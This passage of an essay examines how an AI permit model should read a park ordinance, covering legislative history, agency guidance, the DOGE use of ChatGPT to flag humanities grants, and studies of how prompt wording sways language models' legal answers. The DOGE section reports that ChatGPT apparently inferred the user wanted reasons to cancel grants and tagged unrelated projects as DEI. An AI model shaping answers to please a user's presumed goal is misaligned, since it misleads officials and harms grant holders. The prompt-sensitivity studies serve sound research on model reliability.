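The probability of the commercial aim has risen from about 10% to 49%, so the probability that a permit fits the council's aim has fallen from about 90% to 51%. The model should now refuse the robot if wrongly admitting it would be even slightly worse than wrongly refusing it.

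The right figure could be even higher. The calculation treats the clause and the emails as separate clues, but councillors who wanted to hide a commercial aim would have had good reason to write about quiet and safety. If we raise the chance of the clause under that aim from 0.2 to 0.8, to match the other two aims, the probability of the commercial aim becomes 79%.

A user would normally want an assistant to use evidence this strong. If she asks for help with her father's birthday party, she will be annoyed if the assistant ignores an old message in her inbox that mentions he hates surprises. Legal systems often forbid the use of comparable evidence. Britain's old rule against consulting parliamentary debates was one example. American courts give little or no weight to an explanation of a statute that a legislator offers after the vote. In contract law, the parol evidence rule generally stops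 a party from using earlier negotiations to contradict a final written agreement. Most courts would be at least as unwilling to let councillors' private emails determine what an ordinance means.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991, the best-known override in Christiansen and Eskridge's study, reversed several court decisions on job discrimination. For some of the act's provisions, Congress itself forbade readers to rely on any legislative history except one memorandum.

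Because these rules discard information, a model that ignores them may well predict the council's wishes better, but it can still serve the council worse. Suppose the emails are genuine and the council did want to keep trade out. The councillors chose not to put that aim to a public vote, perhaps because residents like cheap deliveries or because the town's lawyer had warned them against it. A model that refused the robot because of that aim would give the councillors a trade ban they never had to defend, and a model that was better at guessing hidden aims would do this more often. The delivery company could not dispute a reason it had never seen, and councillors would soon learn to write emails for the model to find.

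Kolt and colleagues argue for aligning AI with law mainly because of law's legitimacy, which comes from open and publicly accountable procedures. The emails went through no such procedure. Sherrilyn Ifill, a civil rights lawyer quoted in Roll Call, makes a similar complaint about the justices, accusing them of discounting Congress's votes on voting rights because they "know" why Congress cast them.

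Whether a piece of evidence is off limits depends on the question. If someone sued the town for racial discrimination, an American court could look at what officials said before the vote to find out whether they meant to discriminate. The model should therefore keep the emails and tell the department's lawyer if they suggest something unlawful, but it should not use them to interpret "vehicle". That means leaving the third column out of the calculation, which keeps the commercial aim at about 10%. An office would be safer still if it never gave the model access to the councillors' mail.

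A user may also not want an assistant to read her diary, even if it would help the assistant choose better presents, but she can lift that limit by handing the diary over. The councillors' emails, however, would not become part of the ordinance even if all three councillors handed them over.

### Vague words as the price of agreement

The ban on legislative history in the 1991 act protected a compromise. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court had made it harder for workers to challenge hiring practices that exclude more people of one race or sex than another. Employers could defend such practices by citing a business need, but members of Congress could not agree on how strong the need had to be. They settled on the phrase "business necessity" and tied it to the Court's decisions before *Wards Cove*. Those decisions were inconsistent, so each side could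 hope that judges would later agree with it. The one permitted memorandum repeated the formula, and the ban kept both sides from using speeches to add their own definitions.

A user who writes "book a table for Friday" has usually forgotten to give a time, or thinks it is obvious. The user probably has a time in mind, and the assistant can ask. Someone who reads "business necessity" the same way will search for a precise standard that Congress never chose. Nearly all the congressional drafters whom Gluck and Bressman interviewed named the need for consensus as a cause of ambiguity.

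Inverse reward design would handle a vague phrase badly. It would probably treat the vagueness as careless drafting and rely more on its prior assumptions about what the drafters wanted. But the drafters may have chosen the vague wording deliberately as a compromise, and a prior that favoured one side would then give that side something it had failed to win in negotiation.

Suppose the council later allows delivery robots "at reasonable hours", because Ames wanted early mornings, when the paths are empty, and Birch wanted midday, when the park is loud anyway. A model that treated the phrase as a noisy measurement might average the two and choose mid-morning, which neither proposed. It would do better to leave the choice to the parks department.

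*Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, by Nadeem, He and colleagues, treats ambiguity in the "constitutions" that companies write for AI models as a fault to reduce. In its tests, 20 of 56 constitution rules produced no consensus among models in more than half the scenarios. The paper proposes tools that measure a rule's ambiguity and help to rewrite it. This makes sense for a company, which can approve the clearer version itself. But if a permit office used the same tools to sharpen "reasonable hours", it would be making the choice that the councillors had left open.

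The drafters also blamed a lack of time for vague wording, so the model should not assume that every vague word reflects a compromise. A definition that appeared in an early draft and was later removed, or a series of failed amendments, is better evidence of one.

Some users are vague because they haven't decided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person may find some options impossible to compare, in which case she has no hidden preference for an assistant to discover. A good assistant then helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. A couple may even ask for a "relaxing" holiday because the vague word lets them avoid arguing about whether to go to the beach. So this difference, too, is one of degree. Vagueness that comes from bargaining is common in legislation and rarer in chat, where the assistant can also ask the user to choose right away.

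### The legislature that passed the law and the one sitting now

*Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (Eskridge, 1987) argues that a statute's meaning can change with its surroundings. On this view, an interpreter weighs the text, the enacting legislature's expectations, and what has happened since. A clear text normally prevails. If the text is unclear and society or the surrounding law has changed a good deal, the present context should count for more than the original expectations.

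*United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) shows why Eskridge's approach might appeal to a judge. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in job training. A Louisiana aluminium plant reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held under 2% of its skilled jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. A white worker sued. The Court upheld the programme and said it was following the purpose of the 1964 Congress, which had mainly been thinking about employers who shut Black workers out. Eskridge's approach would let a judge admit that the question had changed since 1964.

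Suppose the park ordinance dates from 1975 and the present councillors like delivery robots but have not voted on them. A model could predict what the council of 1975 would have decided, or what today's council would decide. The word "vehicle" is unclear here and robots are new, so Eskridge would give the present some weight. A change in the surrounding law would be better evidence than a poll of today's councillors, for example if state legislators had classed slow delivery robots as pedestrians, as Pennsylvania's did in 2020.

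Overrides reflect the views of the sitting legislature. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, which covers 1946 to 1990, finds that Congress was more likely to override a decision the further it was from the views of pivotal legislators. A model trained to avoid being overridden would therefore learn to follow the current members' preferences. It might rarely be overridden, yet it would be changing old statutes in ways those members had never voted for.

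In *Statutory Interpretation as Diplomacy*, Brudney accepts that courts often do what Eskridge describes but doubts that they should. He argues that the method lets judges reshape a legislature's priorities in light of later changes, some of which judges made themselves, and so tilts statutes towards the judges' own policy preferences. This is made worse because getting Congress to reverse them is slow and difficult, and the fall in overrides since the 1990s strengthens his point. The danger is greater with a model, because its sense of present values comes from its training. A new version from the developer could change the town's law without anyone in the town deciding to change it.

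The case for updating a statute's interpretation is stronger inside an agency. *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in the Administrative State* argues that this is the only plausible approach for officials who write rules and enforce a statute, because their job is to make it work in current conditions. This supports letting the parks department adapt its rules to robots, but not letting the model do so.

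Legislators can also influence how far a statute adapts. Eskridge, in *The Dynamic Theorization of Statutory Interpretation*, suggests studying how they might draft statutes to limit or increase adaptation. A council could leave little room for it by listing the banned machines by type, or a lot by banning "anything unsuitable for a park".

The same problem arises with individuals. A user might tell her assistant in January never to order her cigarettes, then ask for a packet in March. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people change through learning, reflection, drift and deliberate effort, and sometimes because they adapt to bad circumstances. An assistant that served only the latest preference might encourage preferences that are easy to satisfy. There is no agreed formula for weighing a person's past, present and future selves.

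A user's new message will usually replace her old one, even if the assistant first reminds her of what she said before. But a statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it, even if every member who voted for it is dead and nobody now in office would vote for it.

### People who have to obey the text

The delivery company may have chosen a quiet, slow robot because the ordinance mentions quiet and safety. Parents may let toddlers wander on the paths because a sign at the gate bans vehicles. None of them wrote the ordinance, but all of them have made plans based on what it appears to mean. In *McBoyle*, the case about the stolen aeroplane, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law should give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". Private emails cannot give that warning, and neither can a new reading that a court or a model adopts after people have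 acted. This is one reason to take seriously *The Injustice of Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (D'Amato, 2010), which criticizes Eskridge's method.

When a legislature corrects a court's reading of a statute, the need for notice can keep the correction from applying to past events. A user who tells an assistant that it misunderstood her expects it to redo the work, but Christiansen and Eskridge found that most overrides meant to restore a statute's proper meaning were not retroactive. An earlier version of the 1991 act would have reversed some of the Court's decisions retroactively, but Congress left those provisions out of the final act, and the Court applied a strong presumption against reading them back in. The employers in those disputes had been able to rely on the Court's reading, although Congress thought it was wrong.

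Notice matters most when the government punishes someone. It matters less when a department refuses a company's permit for next month, since the company can still change its plans. But if the department based its refusal on an aim it had not disclosed, the company would not know what to change.

An institution's rules bind people, but most of a user's requests to an assistant don't. If a user writes "Tuesday" and plainly means Wednesday, the assistant can follow her meaning without wronging anyone. If a model does the same with a published closing date, an applicant who relied on that date may miss out on a permit. Some requests to an assistant do affect other people. When a manager has it send out next week's shifts, for example, her staff will rely on the message. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a good assistant to respect the interests of people other than its user.

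### What perfect knowledge would leave

One way to separate differences of kind from differences of degree is to imagine the model could read every mind in the town without error.

| Difference | With perfect knowledge of everyone's mind | Kind or degree |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections come slowly | It matters less, because the model needs fewer corrections | Degree |
| Vague words may hide no answer | It remains, but some users are undecided too | Degree |
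| Aims change over time | It remains, but for users as well | Degree |
| Only a formal vote changes the text | It remains, and a user needs no vote | Kind |
| Some accurate evidence is off limits | It remains, and councillors cannot waive the rule | Kind |
| Other people must obey the text | It remains, because they cannot read minds | Kind |

The differences of kind come from legal force, not from the number of people involved. A will has legal force, as the ordinance does, but it has only one author, who cannot answer questions by the time anyone applies it. She usually needed witnesses to make it valid, so even a sincere note on the back of an envelope may not change it. Courts limit the evidence they will hear about what she wanted, and her heirs have rights under the text. Five friends who ask an assistant to plan a trip are a group, yet they can change the plan by sending a message.

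This fits the alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, which is to align an AI system with the standards of its role. They argue that developers already do this more than they admit, since the people who rate a model's answers in training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to help settle the standards for each role. Legislatures and courts have already settled many of a permit officer's standards, including which procedures she must follow and which evidence she may use.

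A model in that role can still make inferences, as long as it starts from the right evidence. For the delivery robot, that evidence is the enacted words, including the clause about quiet and safety, and the model has to disregard the emails.

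## Whether guidance and officials' instructions can stand in for the statute

A permit model may rarely read the ordinance. The parks department would probably give it the rule on maintenance vehicles, a staff manual, the leaflet and a prompt written by a manager. The ordinance might be one file among many, or missing. Human clerks often work the same way. Few people who process benefit claims open the statute on a normal day, because someone above them has already turned it into steps.

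The model therefore infers what the council wants largely from the department's interpretation of the ordinance. That is often better evidence than a fresh reading of the ordinance, because the department has watched the park for years. For example, its manual might warn that carts wider than a metre block wheelchairs on the lakeside path, a safety problem that the definitions of the ordinance's words wouldn't reveal. But the department can also misstate the ordinance or tell the model to do something the council never asked for.

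### Reasons published with a rule

Regulations are usually the best of these materials, partly because agencies often have to explain them. When a US federal agency makes a rule after public comment, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The law professor Kevin Stack argued in *Interpreting Regulations* (2012) that courts should read a rule in light of that statement. Courts already judge a rule's validity by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so it would be odd to ignore those reasons when interpreting it.

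The textualist objection to committee reports has much less force here, since the agency issues the rule and the explanation together.

Suppose the parks department explained its maintenance exemption by noting that gardeners need trucks to clear fallen branches, and that they finish before most visitors arrive. The delivery company then fits its robot with a litter-picking arm and calls it a maintenance vehicle. The exemption's wording alone might support that claim, but the explanation shows that the department meant to allow work the park can't do without. The exemption therefore doesn't cover a robot that delivers lunches and occasionally picks up litter. Many small towns publish no such explanation, so the model has to rely on the rule's wording.

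### How much weight courts give an agency's view

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), seven employees of a Texas meat-packing plant sought overtime pay for nights they had spent on the premises to answer fire alarms, which were rare. The federal official who administered the wage law had published a bulletin on waiting time, and he thought these hours should count as work, except for time spent sleeping and eating. The Supreme Court held that his view did not bind judges, but they could use it for guidance. Its weight depended on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how good his reasons were and whether he had been consistent. Justice Robert Jackson called this the "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Courts can still give officials' views this kind of weight after *Loper Bright*.

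When an agency interprets its own regulation, courts sometimes go further and accept its reading. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) concerned a Vietnam veteran who wanted his disability benefits backdated to a claim he had made in the early 1980s. A rule allowed this if "relevant" service records had been missing from his file, and the Department of Veterans Affairs read "relevant" narrowly. The Supreme Court kept the practice of deferring to such readings but limited it. A judge may defer only after using every ordinary tool of interpretation and still finding the rule genuinely ambiguous. Even then, the reading must be reasonable, draw on the agency's expertise, be its official position and reflect considered judgment. This excludes arguments invented for the lawsuit and new readings that unfairly surprise people who relied on an old one. When the case returned to the appeals court, it decided that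 "relevant" was not ambiguous and ruled against the veteran without deferring to the department.

Justice Elena Kagan defended deferring to an agency's reading of its own rules by comparing it to asking the person who wrote a memo or an email what it means. She conceded that the comparison is weaker when the agency never foresaw the question, or when many years have passed. It also applies only to rules the agency wrote. The parks department can explain what it meant by "maintenance vehicle", but it did not write the ban on vehicles, so it can only interpret the ban as an informed reader.

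A permit model can use both tests almost unchanged. If the department has published a reasoned reading of "vehicle" and applied it for ten years, the model should give that reading a good deal of weight. It should give far less to a line in last week's email from a busy manager, even if only the email mentions delivery robots by name.

### What guidance leaves out

In a 2017 article on the plain-language guides of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky used the word "simplexity" for clear, simple explanations that give no sign that the law is complicated. A guide may present a disputed rule as settled or leave out an exception. They later found simplexity in automated tools too, such as an IRS web page that gives taxpayers an answer based on their responses to a few questions.

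Some official guides misstate the law. The IRS's guide to retirement accounts used to say that savers could make one tax-free transfer of a certain kind per account each year. In 2014 the US Tax Court held that the statute allows only one a year across all of a saver's accounts. The IRS applied the court's reading only from 2015, which spared most people who had relied on the guide.

People who rely on an official's mistake usually have no right to leniency. In 1945 a local representative of a federal insurance programme told farmers in Idaho that the programme would cover wheat they had replanted on winter-wheat land. A regulation excluded that wheat, but the farmers did not know about it. Drought destroyed the crop, and in 1947 the Supreme Court ruled against the farmers by five votes to four. An applicant could be in the same position if a permit model repeated an error in the department's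 manual without checking it against the ordinance.

Blank and Osofsky defend official "legal explainers", such as fact sheets and website summaries, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Blank & Osofsky on Agency Legal Explainers in the Age of AI* (2026). Explainers make the law public at no charge and show how the agency sees it. Blank and Osofsky argue that AI systems from private companies often state the law incorrectly, give inconsistent answers and fail to convey which rules an agency cares most about enforcing. They want agencies to label their explainers as official, aim them at the people who most need reliable information and warn the public about faulty AI advice.

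Their defence is persuasive for a member of the public, who needs a short and mostly accurate account from a source with some responsibility for it. Someone deciding a case needs more than that, so the model can send a visitor the leaflet but has to read the ordinance itself before ruling on the robot.

The leaflet, for example, shortens the ordinance to "no motors," which is both too broad and too narrow, because it would keep out an electric wheelchair and let in a horse-drawn carriage. Under *Skidmore* it has little power to persuade, since the department gave no reasons, shows no sign of having considered robots, and lets its own gardeners drive a truck. The wording does suggest that the leaflet's writers thought first of engines. That is mild evidence that noise and danger worried them more than wheels did, which gives the model little reason to refuse a silent robot.

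The leaflet matters more if someone has relied on it. Suppose the ban turns out to cover bicycles and a warden stops a cyclist who had read "no motors" in the leaflet at the gate. The model cannot rewrite the ordinance for her, but it could recommend a warning instead of a fine, and it should tell the department to correct the leaflet.

### A question the statute did not ask

The leaflet's writers were at least trying to summarise the ordinance. In 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created by executive order, gave ChatGPT a test that did not come from the statute. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, described what they did in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

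Congress created the endowment in 1965 to support research, teaching and public programmes in the humanities. Its chairperson awards grants but must normally receive a recommendation first from a council of private citizens. The statute authorises him to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. It also directs him to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

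In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "to the maximum extent allowed by law". The endowment's staff rated their open grants as low, medium, high or not applicable for their connection to DEI. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cut among those the staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

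More than 1,400 grants ended in early April 2025. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE had classed as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. DOGE also treated grants as suspect because they dated from the Biden administration, and it kept only about forty.

Some of ChatGPT's answers were plain mistakes. It answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. Its explanation for the last one described the lobbying and then added "#DEI". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its user wanted reasons to cancel grants. The words "at all" in the prompt probably made this worse. A better prompt and a stronger model would probably have removed most of these errors.

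Other answers were correct by the test Fox had set. One project would have digitised African-American newspapers from California, and ChatGPT answered yes because the project would share "underrepresented voices", which does relate to DEI, at least a little. But Fox was treating a reason Congress had given for funding projects as a reason to cancel them. A more accurate model would have found more projects of this kind and so taken the endowment further from its statute.

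An office testing this system could find that ChatGPT's answers agreed with Fox's own judgment and conclude that the system worked. Fox did agree with many of the answers. Asked about a film on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War, he testified that it was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". To find the fault, the office would have to compare the question given to ChatGPT with the statute.

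Trump's order at least required agencies to stay within the law, so an official who read it carefully would have gone back to the statute. Fox left that condition out of the prompt. The instruction ChatGPT received didn't mention what Congress wanted, and a one-line grant description could not supply that information.

This matters because Fox was deciding about money that Congress had set aside for purposes it had chosen. An ordinary user who asks an assistant which of his magazine subscriptions relate at all to sport, so that he can cancel them, can set that standard himself because the money is his.

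### What the court held

McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. DOGE had no statutory authority over the endowment's grants, it had penalised grant holders for their viewpoints and political associations, violating the First Amendment, and it had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants, violating the Fifth. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act.

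She found that Congress had by statute given the chairperson the power over grants, and that DOGE had taken it from the acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald had asked Fox to spare projects that had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE drafted the termination letters and typed in McDonald's signature. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons.

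McMahon also objected to the test DOGE applied. Congress had never forbidden the endowment to fund work on race, religion or historical injustice. Congress had told the chairperson to take account of diversity and underrepresentation, which DOGE treated as disqualifying.

The government argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, chosen the test and adopted the results, and the government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a "yes" and kept the grant. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, takes the main lesson of the case to be that an agency is responsible for what it does with a language model, as it is with any other tool.

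The judge ordered the government to withdraw its termination letters, but The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that she did not require it to pay the money immediately.

*DOGE’s cuts to Jewish humanities grants were unconstitutional, judge rules* (Lapin, 2026) reports that a White House spokesman called the ruling "egregiously wrong" and contrary to Supreme Court precedent. Higher courts may well narrow it. The constitutional rulings look more vulnerable, since judges disagree about when a funding cut amounts to punishing a viewpoint. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* describes appeal judges in another case as sceptical of a free-speech claim by an Illinois nonprofit that had lost education grants.

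The statutory ruling matters more for reading a mandate, and it seems firmer, but it depends on the finding that DOGE made the decisions. McDonald testified that he made the final decisions. If a higher court believed him, it would have to ask whether a chairperson may cancel grants for these reasons. The government could then rely on a regulation that lets an agency end an award when it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". A model that read only those words might approve the cancellations. But the same sentence limits the power "to the extent authorized by law", so the model would still need to check the statute.

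### "Not required by statute"

The letters to grant holders cited a different executive order, under which the endowment was to eliminate all "non-statutorily required activities and functions". This test is a poor guide to what Congress wanted, although it sounds more faithful than Fox's because it mentions the statute. Congress authorised the chairperson to make grants for ten broad purposes and did not require him to fund any particular book or museum. An official applying the test could therefore cancel every one of these grants, even though Congress had voted the money for such grants.

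DOGE planned to apply much the same test to federal regulations. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that DOGE had built an AI tool to search about 200,000 federal rules for those the law no longer required, and that it hoped to drop roughly half. The housing department had already used the tool on more than a thousand sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the paper that the tool sometimes flagged correctly worded regulations as misreadings of the law. A White House spokesman said that no single plan had been approved.

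The employee described errors of reading, which better models should make less often. Asking whether a statute requires each rule is the harder problem, because many regulations settle details that Congress left to the agency, and they carry out the mandate even though no statute demanded them. The parks department's maintenance exemption also carries out its ordinance without being required by it. A model that searched for unrequired rules would list the exemption for repeal, and if it were repealed, the gardeners would have to carry fallen branches out by hand.

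An office would do better to ask a model whether the statute permits the rule and whether the rule still does any good. A model can help a lawyer answer the first question. The second requires evidence about the park and a decision by someone with authority. Federal agencies also generally have to give notice and take comments before they repeal a rule.

A Republican House bill introduced in January 2026 comes closer to this. According to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026), it would have the White House budget office run a yearly AI search for redundant and outdated rules. The agency responsible for each rule would decide what to do about it, and the bill's supporters deny that it would make "automatic cuts". If Congress passed the bill, it would also have asked for the search, which DOGE could not claim for its tool. Much would still depend on whether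 officials checked the AI's list or simply acted on it.

### Rules that a model drafts

Officials at the US Department of Transportation want a language model to write rules as well as search them. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to have Google's Gemini do 80% to 90% of the work of drafting regulations. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), written by a lawyer at Governing for Impact who criticises the plan, quotes the department's chief lawyer as saying that a draft rule "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes". The chief lawyer also said that the department did not need even a very good rule, only one that was "good enough".

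Ascher points out that an agency must consider the relevant factors, respond to public comments and explain its decision, and that courts strike down rules with serious errors of fact or logic. He thinks officials who only proofread Gemini's output would not meet these duties, though he admits nobody has tested the argument in court.

By August the department was also using AI to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of a Bloomberg report, adds that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a tool that judged whether each commenter supported or opposed a proposed rule. Such tools could help staff work through a very large number of comments, but a label reading "opposed" leaves out the commenter's reasons. An agency isn't holding a vote, so an engineer who explains why a brake will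 fail deserves an answer even if ten thousand other people like the rule.

Machine drafting could also weaken the best reason for trusting regulations. Stack's argument depends on the published reasons being the agency's own. If Gemini wrote them and no official thought about them, a model that later used them to infer the department's purpose would be relying on Gemini's guess about the department's thinking. One supporter of the transport plan reportedly called the detailed explanations that accompany rules "word salad", which suggests they may not be read closely.

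Reasons first drafted by a machine can still have value, just as a minister's speech can when an aide wrote it. The agency makes the reasons its own if a responsible official reads them, corrects them and would defend them in court. Ascher accepts that language models could be well suited to reviewing research, finding weaknesses in a proposal and drafting analysis, provided officials can check the results. Under *Skidmore*, a court would ask how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, and twenty minutes would be weak evidence of thoroughness.

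### What elected leaders may change

The best argument for following officials' instructions is that people elect a president or a mayor partly to change what agencies do. General statutes leave plenty of room for such change. If the endowment's next chairperson could not shift money from modern literature to the American Revolution, the endowment would indefinitely follow the tastes of whoever awarded the last grants.

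The government made a version of this argument in the humanities case. It quoted Justice William Rehnquist's partial dissent in a 1983 Supreme Court case about the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. He wrote that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its programmes. McMahon agreed that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But she noted that the government had left out Rehnquist's next point, that the agency must stay "within the bounds established by Congress".

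Officials can therefore use an instruction to choose among the things a statute allows, but not to reverse what the statute favours or add a test that nobody with authority has adopted. Of four instructions that a parks manager might put in the permit model's prompt, not all stay within these limits.

| Instruction | What it does | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Handle applications from disabled visitors first" | Sets the order of work | Follow it |
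| "Allow robots only on the north path this year" | Makes a policy that the department may have power to make | Follow it if the department has adopted it by the required procedure, and otherwise ask |
| "Treat anything with a motor as a vehicle" | Interprets the ordinance | Draft the decision on that reading, set out its own reading beside it, and leave an official to sign |
| "Refuse anything that relates at all to business" | Adds an aim the council did not enact | Decline to apply it, and report it to the department's lawyer |

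The third instruction is the hardest. The model has good reasons to think that the ban does not cover this robot, but the department is responsible for the decision and might have information the model lacks. If the model overruled its managers whenever it preferred another reading, it would get in the way of their work and sometimes be wrong. But one manager could in effect change the ordinance for every applicant if the model silently adopted any reading it was given. The model can instead show the official both readings, which takes little time, and the company can see from the file what it needs to challenge.

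The fourth instruction resembles Fox's question in both source and breadth, though it looks harmless because the manager may only want fewer vans in the park. A florist's trip to deliver a wreath to the war memorial relates to business, as does a nurse's trip to a patient's picnic when her agency sends her.

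## What tests show about how language models read rules

Advice on how the permit model should read the ordinance is useful only if the model can follow it. Researchers have tested language models on much of what the job requires, such as judging what people take a word to mean, weighing wording against purpose and applying one rule consistently. Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so today's models would probably make fewer mistakes. But some of the mistakes come from how people word the question or score the answer, and a better model won't remove those.

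### Asking a model what a word means

The best-known proposal comes from Kevin Newsom, a textualist judge on a US federal appeals court. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) concerned a contractor, James Snell, who had installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's garden. A girl injured herself on it, her family sued, and Snell's insurance covered him only if the job was "landscaping". The court ruled for the insurer on another ground, but Newsom wrote separately to describe an experiment in which he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether installing such a trampoline counted. ChatGPT answered that the installation could count as landscaping.

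Newsom proposed that textualists use language models as one tool among several, alongside dictionaries. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) gives his reasons: the models learn from text by all sorts of people, they take account of context, and anyone can use them. He also thought them "probably less vulnerable to manipulation than dictionaries and canons", provided judges disclose how they used them.

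Later that year, Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon*. The federal sentencing guidelines add time for a robber who "physically restrained" someone, and the court had to decide whether threatening a person with a gun was enough. Newsom asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase meant, and the answers mostly stressed physical force or barriers.

Consulting a language model about what a statute means suits textualism well, because textualists hold that a statute means what its words conveyed to an ordinary reader. A textualist judge would therefore like to know what ordinary readers think. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful method would be to poll a hundred of them, and a language model looks like a cheap substitute for that poll.

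The law professor Kevin Tobia has already run the poll for the park ordinance. He asked 2,800 English speakers whether buses, bicycles, ambulances and other things were vehicles. Pruss and Allen report that scholars have reproduced his results fairly well by two methods. One is to ask a model what share of the public would call each thing a vehicle. The other is to measure how close a model's numerical representation of "vehicle" is to those of words like "bicycle". Both methods' results correlated significantly with the survey.

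That is encouraging, but a correlation over a whole list depends heavily on the easy items. A method that rates buses high and prams low will correlate well with the survey even if it is unreliable about items in between, such as the delivery robot.

### How the answer depends on the question

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, tested whether careful use of a model prevents manipulation. They put Newsom's questions to Ministral-8B, a small model that anyone can download and run, and fixed its settings so that others could repeat the test. Its answers resembled the ones Newsom had received. When they added "If not, what would you call it?" to the trampoline question, the model now answered that installing a trampoline was not typically landscaping. When they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained",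 its list included feeling held back emotionally.

Waldon and colleagues searched for wording that would have this effect, and they took one answer per question from one small model. They call their test a proof of concept and concede that larger models may be harder to sway. The result still counts against Newsom's claim about manipulation, because the added words look harmless and a judge could have written them in good faith.

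A model can also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Waldon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. ChatGPT gave a plain yes 68 times, said 18 times that the job could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and attached conditions 14 times.

A permit office writes its question once and uses it for every application. If that template happens to favour refusal, it works like a rule, though nobody adopted it as one. A leading question from a judge, by contrast, affects one case, and the other side's lawyers can object to it.

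In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of wording more systematically. They gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, based on real policies, and asked whether the policy covered the loss. They asked each question in nine forms with the same content. Some swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some added a "not".

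Six of the models gave the same answer to nearly every scenario under the plainest form of the question, and three of those never varied. Models gave the same answer to all nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The larger models were more consistent than that figure suggests. For three of the models, this table shows how many of the 138 scenarios received the model's more common answer five, six, seven, eight or nine times out of nine.

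| Model | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 75 | 48 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |

The smallest of these was close to chance. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine forms of the question in 125 scenarios. Some forms were hard to follow, such as one asking whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered. Purushothama and colleagues accept that people struggle with that form too. But even when the four worst forms were left out, the answers to the other five all matched only a third of the time.

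They then compared the models with more than 1,300 native English speakers who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study, about thirty for each scenario. GPT-4's answers came closest to theirs. With the plainest question, its answers accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for turning its probabilities into a yes or no, GPT-4 matched the human majority 83% of the time. A program that always answered "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time.

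One case GPT-4 got wrong involved Belinda, a sculptor whose insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from "an internal source", such as a burst pipe. She filled a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people agreed. It seems to have matched the pattern of a household leak and given too little weight to the word "water". A model with the same habit might treat the delivery robot as a van because both carry parcels.

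### What has changed with newer models

Newsom's argument for trusting models relied on the amount of text they have read. To test whether that was enough, Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and found that it wasn't. They also read off the first word of each answer, so the models had no chance to reason first. The results are therefore strong evidence against Newsom's reason for trusting models, but weaker evidence against the models that offices use now.

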